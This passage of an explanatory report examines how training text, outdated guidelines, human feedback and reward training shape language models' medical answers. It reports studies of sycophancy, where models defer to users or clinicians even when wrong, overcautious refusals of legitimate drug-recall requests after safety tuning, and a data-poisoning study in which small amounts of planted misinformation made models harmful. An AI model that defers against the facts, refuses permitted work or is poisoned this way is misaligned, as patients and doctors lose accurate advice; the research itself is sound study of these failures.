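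### Changing the training text

A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the model changes. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with small models and mathematics problems. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the right solution's share of the probability:

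share = P(right) / (P(right) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59 per cent, a mild preference for the right solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, falling short of 50 because of the length of the solutions. Training had filtered out some of the random errors but not the consistent ones, except when the false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case, models somewhat favoured the right solution.

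Medical myths are usually consistent errors, because thousands of pages repeat the same one. If the result carries over to medicine, pretraining would not filter out these myths just because they are false. Random errors are also less dangerous because each one appears on fewer pages. If half the pages about the father's symptoms gave the right advice and the other half gave ten different kinds of wrong advice, the right advice would still be the most common by far.

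More pretraining does not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different stages of training on surprising truths, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. The models' ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true did not improve steadily with training.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, likewise concludes in its summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that a small amount of misinformation can produce a harmful model.

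In a corpus the size of Dolma, 0.001 per cent would be about 23 million tokens, which could be a large share of the text on a narrow medical topic. The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that the share of support matters. It also suggests that general medical exams are a poor safeguard, because an exam that covers every specialty would have few questions on any one corrupted topic.

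*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens with models trained on general web text, and measured how a patient's age and ethnicity affected each model's tendency to prescribe opioids. The web-trained models showed a different pattern of bias from the healthcare-trained models, but training on specialist text did not remove the bias, since the healthcare-trained models prescribed too much for some ethnic groups and too little for elderly patients. The patterns also varied with the design of the model, so the corpus was not the only cause.

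These experiments show that training text can cause such errors. They do not show how much of the behaviour of today's models comes from myths already on the web, because nobody in these studies removed the existing pages on a topic such as fluoride and retrained the model.

### Outdated guidance

Medical advice that was correct when it was published can be wrong ten years later. The old page usually stays online, and other pages go on citing it. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the pretraining dataset Dolma for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

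Vladika and colleagues also found 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane considered the evidence too weak to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it had found that they may help a little. Eight models, asked whether the evidence supported each treatment, refuted it or was insufficient, gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would produce the outdated one 33 per cent of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

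Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 per cent and the two wrong answers only 2.9 per cent combined. If its errors had been random, it would have chosen the two wrong answers about twice as often as the outdated one, but it chose them about a fifth as often.

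The models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in pretraining text because fewer people have cited them so far. They did not count the documents, but the pattern Vladika and colleagues found in Dolma fits this explanation.

When Guan and colleagues asked models what older guidelines had recommended, the models were only 25 to 54 per cent as accurate as they were on current guidelines, so old text does not simply outweigh new text. The models seem to have learned parts of both versions without reliably connecting each to its date.

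### What current guidelines can repair

Developers can improve a model's answers without retraining it by giving it the current guideline along with the question. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4, now an old model, on five invented hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. The test took place days after the 2024 guideline came out. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51 per cent when GPT-4 relied on its training and 91 per cent when it had access to the text.

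Results are less consistent when the system has to find the right document itself. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the system found the correct guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have contradicted it, and answered incorrectly.

Even with the right document, a model may apply only part of a change. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 changes. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and applied the change in full:

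| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Suppose an old guideline gave specialists a week to see patients like the father if their risk seemed low, and a new one requires an assessment within 24 hours for all of them. An answer that recommends 24 hours just for high-risk patients applies only part of the change.

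Outdated text explains few of these failures. Only 5.9 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced this to 4.3 per cent. The share of answers that fully applied the change rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent. More common problems included missing conditions, the wrong group of patients and recommendations that were too strong or too weak.

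Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found 144 that did not fully apply the change. Some of these omissions were harmless, but the clinicians judged 61 of the 144 answers clinically wrong, even though the model had received evidence from the updated guideline.

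## Whose judgement does human feedback teach?

Feedback-based fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer preferred by its annotators, the people who choose between answers or rate them. In medicine, the model should move towards expert judgement if the annotators judge medical answers well, but it may move away if they mostly reward confident, well-written answers, even when its base model usually had the right answer. The result depends on who the annotators are, what developers ask them and how developers combine their choices.

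### Who the annotators were

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two early accounts of human feedback, both from 2022. In the first, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared applicants' rankings with their own, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

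In the second, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose people mainly because their conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks.

None of these selection criteria tested medical knowledge. An InstructGPT annotator comparing two replies to the daughter's message about her father's arm would have tried to choose the one OpenAI's researchers would prefer, while an Anthropic annotator would have used their own idea of helpfulness. Either might not have known that ten minutes of weakness can precede a stroke.

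Developers have since made more use of specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers and briefly explained their choices. They could search the internet but not use a language model. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and technology questions (12 per cent of the data) and experience as software engineers for coding questions (22 per cent). The other two categories are general questions and questions in languages other than English, so there is no separate category for medicine.

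Wang and colleagues also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025. But outsiders cannot tell what share of these companies' labels on medical answers comes from clinicians.

Sometimes the annotator is another model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used an open model to label 2,400 answers to legal questions, then had three other models label them again as a check. Switching to the other models' labels left 91.7 per cent of the resulting preferences unchanged. The four models agreed well on correctness, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several judges) of 0.77, but only modestly on faithfulness, at 0.38. Agreement among models does not show that lawyers would choose the same answers.

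### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what an annotator's choice is meant to represent, and distinguishes three possible roles. In the extension role, annotators try to choose as the developers would. In the evidence role, they give the developers new information about the facts or about public opinion. In the authority role, they represent the public and have a right to decide, much as a small legislature would.

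Each role calls for different people and a different response to disagreement:

| Role | A typical question | Who should annotate | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the developers do | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | Is this true, given what you know? | People with expertise in the subject | As a sign that someone is wrong |
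| Evidence about public views | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample | As information to keep |
| Authority | Should the system be able to say this? | A random, representative sample | By a fair procedure, such as a vote |

The InstructGPT annotators mainly had the extension role, and Coyne places the Anthropic annotators in the evidence role. Many projects mix the roles. InstructGPT's annotators, for instance, were told to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

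Coyne assigns the correctness of a medication dose to the evidence role, because the answer does not depend on what anyone prefers. Whether the father needs a doctor today is the same kind of question, so people qualified to answer it should judge it, rather than a representative sample of the public.

Other parts of the reply call for different roles. The developers can decide how formal it should sound. Patients know best which explanations they find clear. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot must remind users that it is not a professional, because the three psychiatrists in the study of mental health answers held incompatible views. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging cannot resolve such differences. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, Coyne would not use the evidence role and would leave the decision to the developers or a representative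 body.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgement on each quality. There is some evidence that this produces more consistent labels. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, pairs of clinicians agreed more often on which answer was safer than on which was better overall. Developers must still decide how much each quality should count, a problem Coyne acknowledges.

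### A worked example

An invented example shows how non-expert labels could make a model worse. A developer asks annotators to compare two replies to the daughter. One is plain and correct, and tells her that her father should see a doctor today. The other is fluent and wrong, with a warm explanation of trapped nerves and advice to wait. Non-experts supply 90 per cent of the labels and prefer the wrong reply 70 per cent of the time. Experts supply the other 10 per cent and prefer it 10 per cent of the time. The wrong reply's overall share of wins is:

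0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.64

The Bradley–Terry formula converts this share into a difference in reward:

reward gap = ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58

Suppose the starting model gives the wrong reply with probability 0.30 and the correct one with probability 0.70. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong reply by exp(0.58 / 0.5), or about 3.2. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.35, which is a probability of 0.58. The model now gives the wrong reply more often than the correct one, although it has lost no medical knowledge.

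The result changes with the experts' share of the labels:

| Labels from experts | Wrong reply wins | Reward gap | Probability of wrong reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 0.01 |

Once experts supply about 16 per cent of the labels, the correct reply is again the more common one, but until their share reaches a third, the feedback still leaves the model worse than it was at the start. A developer who cannot hire more experts could get the same effect by counting each expert label 4.5 times.

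The one-third threshold depends on how often non-experts prefer the wrong reply. If they preferred it 55 per cent of the time, experts would need to supply only 11 per cent of the labels, but if they preferred it 90 per cent of the time, experts would need to supply half. If non-experts usually preferred the correct reply, the feedback would help without any experts.

A weaker penalty magnifies the annotators' error. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.5, and experts still supplied 10 per cent of the labels, the model would give the wrong reply 99 per cent of the time.

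Collecting more labels from the same people does not help either. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, as a reason to trust many annotators on matters of fact, but the theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time. The non-experts in the example are right only 30 per cent of the time, so the majority would choose the wrong reply in 78 per cent of votes with three voters and 92 per cent with eleven.

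Methods for cleaning up labels can also remove the experts' view. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels for each comparison that agreed most closely with one another. This rule makes sense when all the annotators are equally qualified, but in a group of four non-experts and one neurologist, it could easily discard the neurologist's label. The rule also helps explain the dataset's high weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues calculated after removing the outlying labels and the comparisons with large disagreements.

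### How far a taste for style spreads

In the example, only the experts' share of the labels on the medical question matters. A developer could send every medical comparison to doctors, so that experts supplied a small share of the whole dataset but all the labels on medicine. But a real reward model generalises from one subject to another, so if annotators tend to choose longer answers to questions about travel and cooking, it may score longer medical answers higher too.

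Wang and colleagues found a strong effect of length in one of their reward models. They trained two reward models from the same starting model, one on the English comparisons and the other on comparisons in other languages. They then tested both on pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other contained an error:

| Pair | English reward model prefers the correct answer | Multilingual reward model prefers the correct answer |
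|---|---|---|
| Both answers short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Wrong answer longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Wrong answer longer, with headings and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two reward models were equally good at spotting the error when answer length was not a clue. Both started from the same model, so fine-tuning must have caused the difference in the other rows. The datasets differed in their questions as well as their annotators, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. But specialists had labelled about 40 per cent of the English comparisons, and this did not prevent the preference for long answers.

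The instructions annotators receive matter as well as their qualifications. Wang and colleagues asked software engineers to consider not only whether code worked but also whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on these labels picked the correct program 54.8 per cent of the time on a test where style was irrelevant and guessing would score 50. Wang and colleagues suspect the instructions were partly responsible. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that also handle images, researchers revised their instructions to expert annotators, telling them, among other things, to concentrate on major errors. The share of answers on which all annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

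### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform that tests whether clinicians prefer the answers they consider safe. A clinician sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them, picks the better one, and rates both from −2 to +2 on several qualities. An answer fails if it is rated −1, which means it has notable problems and could mislead, or −2, which means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

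Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, a 2026 workshop paper, analysed 18,685 choices by 736 clinicians among answers from 13 models. They found that models the clinicians often preferred could still have substantial failure rates. Their longer paper, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extends the analysis to 26,804 choices and gives the rates. These are some of them, in order of preference:

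| Model | Preference score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model used to score preference, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Llama 3.3 in about 79 per cent of comparisons, although GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. Across the 12 models with published rates, the rank correlation between preference and failures on harmlessness is close to zero.

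These rates are not a fair ranking of the models, because the models answered different questions. Some, including GPT-4o, had to interpret images of heart tracings, a task on which 89.9 per cent of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6 per cent in reproductive health. A model could therefore have a high failure rate because it received harder cases. Llama 3.3's perfect accuracy record also seems to rest on few ratings, since its average score has a very wide margin of error.

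A comparison within pairs avoids this problem, because the same clinician rated two answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues had suitable ratings for 5,168 pairs:

| Quality | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different ratings for harmlessness, they preferred the one they had rated safer 93 per cent of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97 per cent. These figures may overstate the link between ratings and preferences, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

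Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the ties, and argue that a preference between two equally safe answers carries no information about safety. This does no harm when both answers are safe, since it is reasonable to choose the clearer one. But if both are unsafe, annotators still pick one, and training on that choice makes an unsafe answer more probable relative to the other. A comparison records only which answer is better, so it cannot show that neither is good enough. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by letting annotators reject both answers and dropping those pairs.

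Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means the features do not help. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59. Whether an answer refused to help or told the patient to seek care made almost no difference.

Elhassan and colleagues describe length, clarity and completeness as surface features and conclude that these slightly outweigh safety. But the two groups overlap a great deal, since all the features together scored only 0.73. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, because leaving the warning signs of a stroke out of a reply to the daughter makes it both incomplete and dangerous.

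The study gives little reason to think that clinicians choose badly when one of two answers is clearly safer, but it does show that a high preference score does not guarantee a low failure rate. Elhassan and colleagues propose using the ratings to correct the choices. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the team reversed the preference. Recalculating the ranking with these corrections moved several of the more cautious models up.

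### Annotators who contradict themselves

Developers also assume that an annotator would make the same choice again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with two public datasets in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one dataset, the same person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

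In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The requests included three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

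Ghafouri and colleagues then measured each annotator's inconsistency on themes such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected from random groups of requests

A value near 1 means that the person's ratings varied as much across related requests as across unrelated ones. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Inconsistency was therefore associated with a more lenient view of harm, rather than only adding random errors that would cancel out.

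Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether this would change the labels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. In their detailed counts, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, compared with 11 when only the less consistent half did.

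The figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. With only five voters, some borderline labels would flip even if the researchers divided the annotators at random. The measure may also penalise careful people, because requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and someone who notices the differences will give more varied ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

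The annotators were judging general harm, so the result does not show how often doctors contradict themselves about medical answers. In the worked example, if the experts chose at random half the time, they would prefer the wrong reply in 30 per cent of comparisons instead of 10, and would have to supply half the labels, rather than a third, to stop the feedback from making the model worse. Screening annotators by background would not solve the problem in this dataset, because age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

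### Evidence that feedback helps

The worked example assumes that non-experts prefer the wrong answer, but often they may not. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. The beginner found errors in 46 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33 per cent and the expert in 56 per cent. Yet they preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and all 70 cases respectively. Annotators can therefore choose the better answer without noticing every error in the worse one.

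Non-experts can most easily pick the better answer when the answers differ greatly in quality. But developers often compare two answers from similar models, which may be equally fluent and differ in a single fact. A non-expert then has less to judge by besides length and tone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians who checked the content found occasional inaccuracies. It found no major harmful errors overall, so the patients' preference for detail would have done little damage in many of these cases.

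Feedback from a mostly non-medical group can also improve a model's general quality. Wang and colleagues used their English reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B, which raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult real-world requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. Their multilingual reward model, whose ratings depended much less on response length, raised the score only to 69.8. Arena Hard doesn't measure whether medical accuracy improved.

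There is more direct evidence on safety. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* applied DPO and a related method to four small models over several rounds, and raised their scores for detecting harmful medical requests by up to 42 per cent. The feedback was specifically about safety, not about which answer was better overall. There was a trade-off between detecting harmful requests and wrongly refusing safe ones. Wrongful refusals matter in medicine because a chatbot that declined to discuss the father's arm could delay his treatment, just as one that told his daughter to wait could.

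## Why do fine-tuned models defer to users and overstate their confidence?

Feedback can also reward agreeing with users and sounding confident, which may lead a model to give a worse answer than it is capable of giving. It might accept the daughter's suggestion that her father had slept on his arm, or tell her that he is certainly fine when his condition is uncertain.

### Do raters reward agreement?

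Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants for it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

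Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encouraged models to defer to users. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then measured how well each feature predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

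The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

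Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contributed, along with feedback.

Agreement is often correct, which makes these results harder to interpret. If the daughter says that her father should see a doctor today, a good model agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They compared the answers that people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets, including the Anthropic one:

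| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

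Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the Anthropic comparisons, which is a reward gap of 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If nothing else affected the reward, a β of 0.5 would double the odds of the agreeable answer and a β of 0.1 would multiply them by about 35. Real reward models respond to many other qualities, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, so the actual effect is unknown.

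The researchers also tested training with rubrics. Claude Opus wrote rubrics for 20 desirable values, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement, although Claude had not been told to include this. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. When the values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

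Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Fine-tuning can therefore make models defer to users even if most annotators don't prefer deference.

### Two names for one drug

In medicine, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested deference with requests that contradicted facts the models had learned. They asked models to write a note warning people that a drug had new side effects and telling them to take another instead, when both names referred to the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain). The test used 50 drugs, ranging from common to rare in public training corpora.

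The team's earlier work had found that all five models could match these brand and generic names almost perfectly. The models still wrote most of the notes. The researchers then added hints to the prompt that the model could refuse if it found a logical flaw and that it should first recall the drug's brand and generic names.

| Model | Wrote the note when simply asked | Refused after both hints |
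|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 of 50 | 33 of 50, without the right reason |

Permission to refuse was enough on its own for GPT-4 and GPT-4o to turn down more than 60 per cent of the requests.

Checking a model's knowledge matters because the same failure could have two causes. Suppose a daughter asks for a note telling her father not to worry, because he had a transient ischaemic attack and not a mini-stroke. "Mini-stroke" is an everyday name for the same condition. A model might write the note because it has not learned this, in which case more medical text in pretraining could help. But if it can match the terms when asked directly, missing knowledge is a poor explanation, and the problem lies in how it uses what it has learned.

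Results from further fine-tuning support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples in which a model refused such a request and explained why, then tested both on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 per cent, and 79 per cent of its answers gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 30 to 99 per cent, with the right reason in 70 per cent of answers. The training examples could not have taught the models the names of these drugs, so they must have learned them earlier.

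The training also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. Out of 20, half of them about real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals, but a system that refuses requests about real recalls could also put patients at risk.

Some of the original requests were less illogical than the researchers assumed. A brand-name drug and its generic version share an active ingredient, but their other ingredients can differ, and a manufacturing fault can affect only one of them. A careful model would still point out that the active ingredient is the same. The five models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

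The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reduce this behaviour, but not that fine-tuning caused it. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training models to be helpful, but they did not test base models. A base model might write the note too, because a text that starts with a warning about a drug usually goes on to recommend an alternative.

### When a clinician shares an opinion

Doctors often tell a colleague what they suspect before asking for advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how such suggestions affect models, using 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then saw the case again with a clinician's suggested diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The clinician's list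 of diagnoses was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading one, which left it out.

With the expert's list, all 21 versions included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading list, they included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 with it.

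The gain overstates how much the models' reasoning improved, because they could copy the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list. The loss is harder to excuse, because a model that had already found the right diagnosis could have kept it alongside the clinician's suggestions.

Changing one's mind after hearing a colleague is not an error in itself. Suppose a model considers a transient ischaemic attack 60 per cent likely and a migraine 40 per cent likely. A neurologist who picks the right one of the two 80 per cent of the time says it was a migraine. If the neurologist's errors are independent of the model's, the new odds of a transient ischaemic attack are:

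(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.375

The model's original answer now has a 27 per cent probability of being right, so the model should favour migraine. If the same opinion came from a student who is right 55 per cent of the time, that probability would fall only to 55 per cent, and the model should keep its original answer.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly. An ideal model would change its answer every time in the first column below and never in the second.

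| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 deferred almost regardless of who was right, so a doctor learns almost nothing from their agreement. The reasoning models usually kept their answers, even when they were wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning changed its answer often, but it distinguished good arguments from bad ones better than GPT-4o did.

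Lopez and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to fine-tuning for consumer use, but they did not compare base models with tuned ones. The two Qwen3 models share a base model but differ in their fine-tuning, so comparing them gives some evidence of its effect. However, the Thinking version also works through a case at length before answering, and that alone might make it less likely to defer to users.

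The models could also adjust for a clinician's reliability when the prompt mentioned it. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this removed the loss from misleading lists without reducing the benefit of expert ones. Part of the problem may therefore be that models treat a clinician's opinion as expert advice when it comes without caveats.

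### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies. Imagine that a model answers 100 medical questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions: 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 0 = 12 points.

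A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the table is right 66 per cent of the time, so it could reduce its calibration error to zero by reporting 66 per cent confidence for every question. A doctor could not then use the confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

Researchers measure a model's confidence mainly by reading the probability it assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, or by asking it to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The two measures can differ greatly.

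### Why tuning can damage calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an answer on a type of question where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. With two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

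Training with rewards can make a model more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Suppose that the usual answer is right for 60 per cent of a set of questions, and that the model gives it with probability 0.60 but cannot tell which questions are the exceptions. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual answer earns 0.6 on average and the alternative 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula for penalised training multiplies the odds of the usual answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. This raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.92, although it is still right only 60 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy rises from 52 to 58 per cent because it chooses the better answer more often.

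Benchmarks can also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right then scores higher on average by guessing, even when a doctor would want it to say it is uncertain.

### Base and tuned models compared

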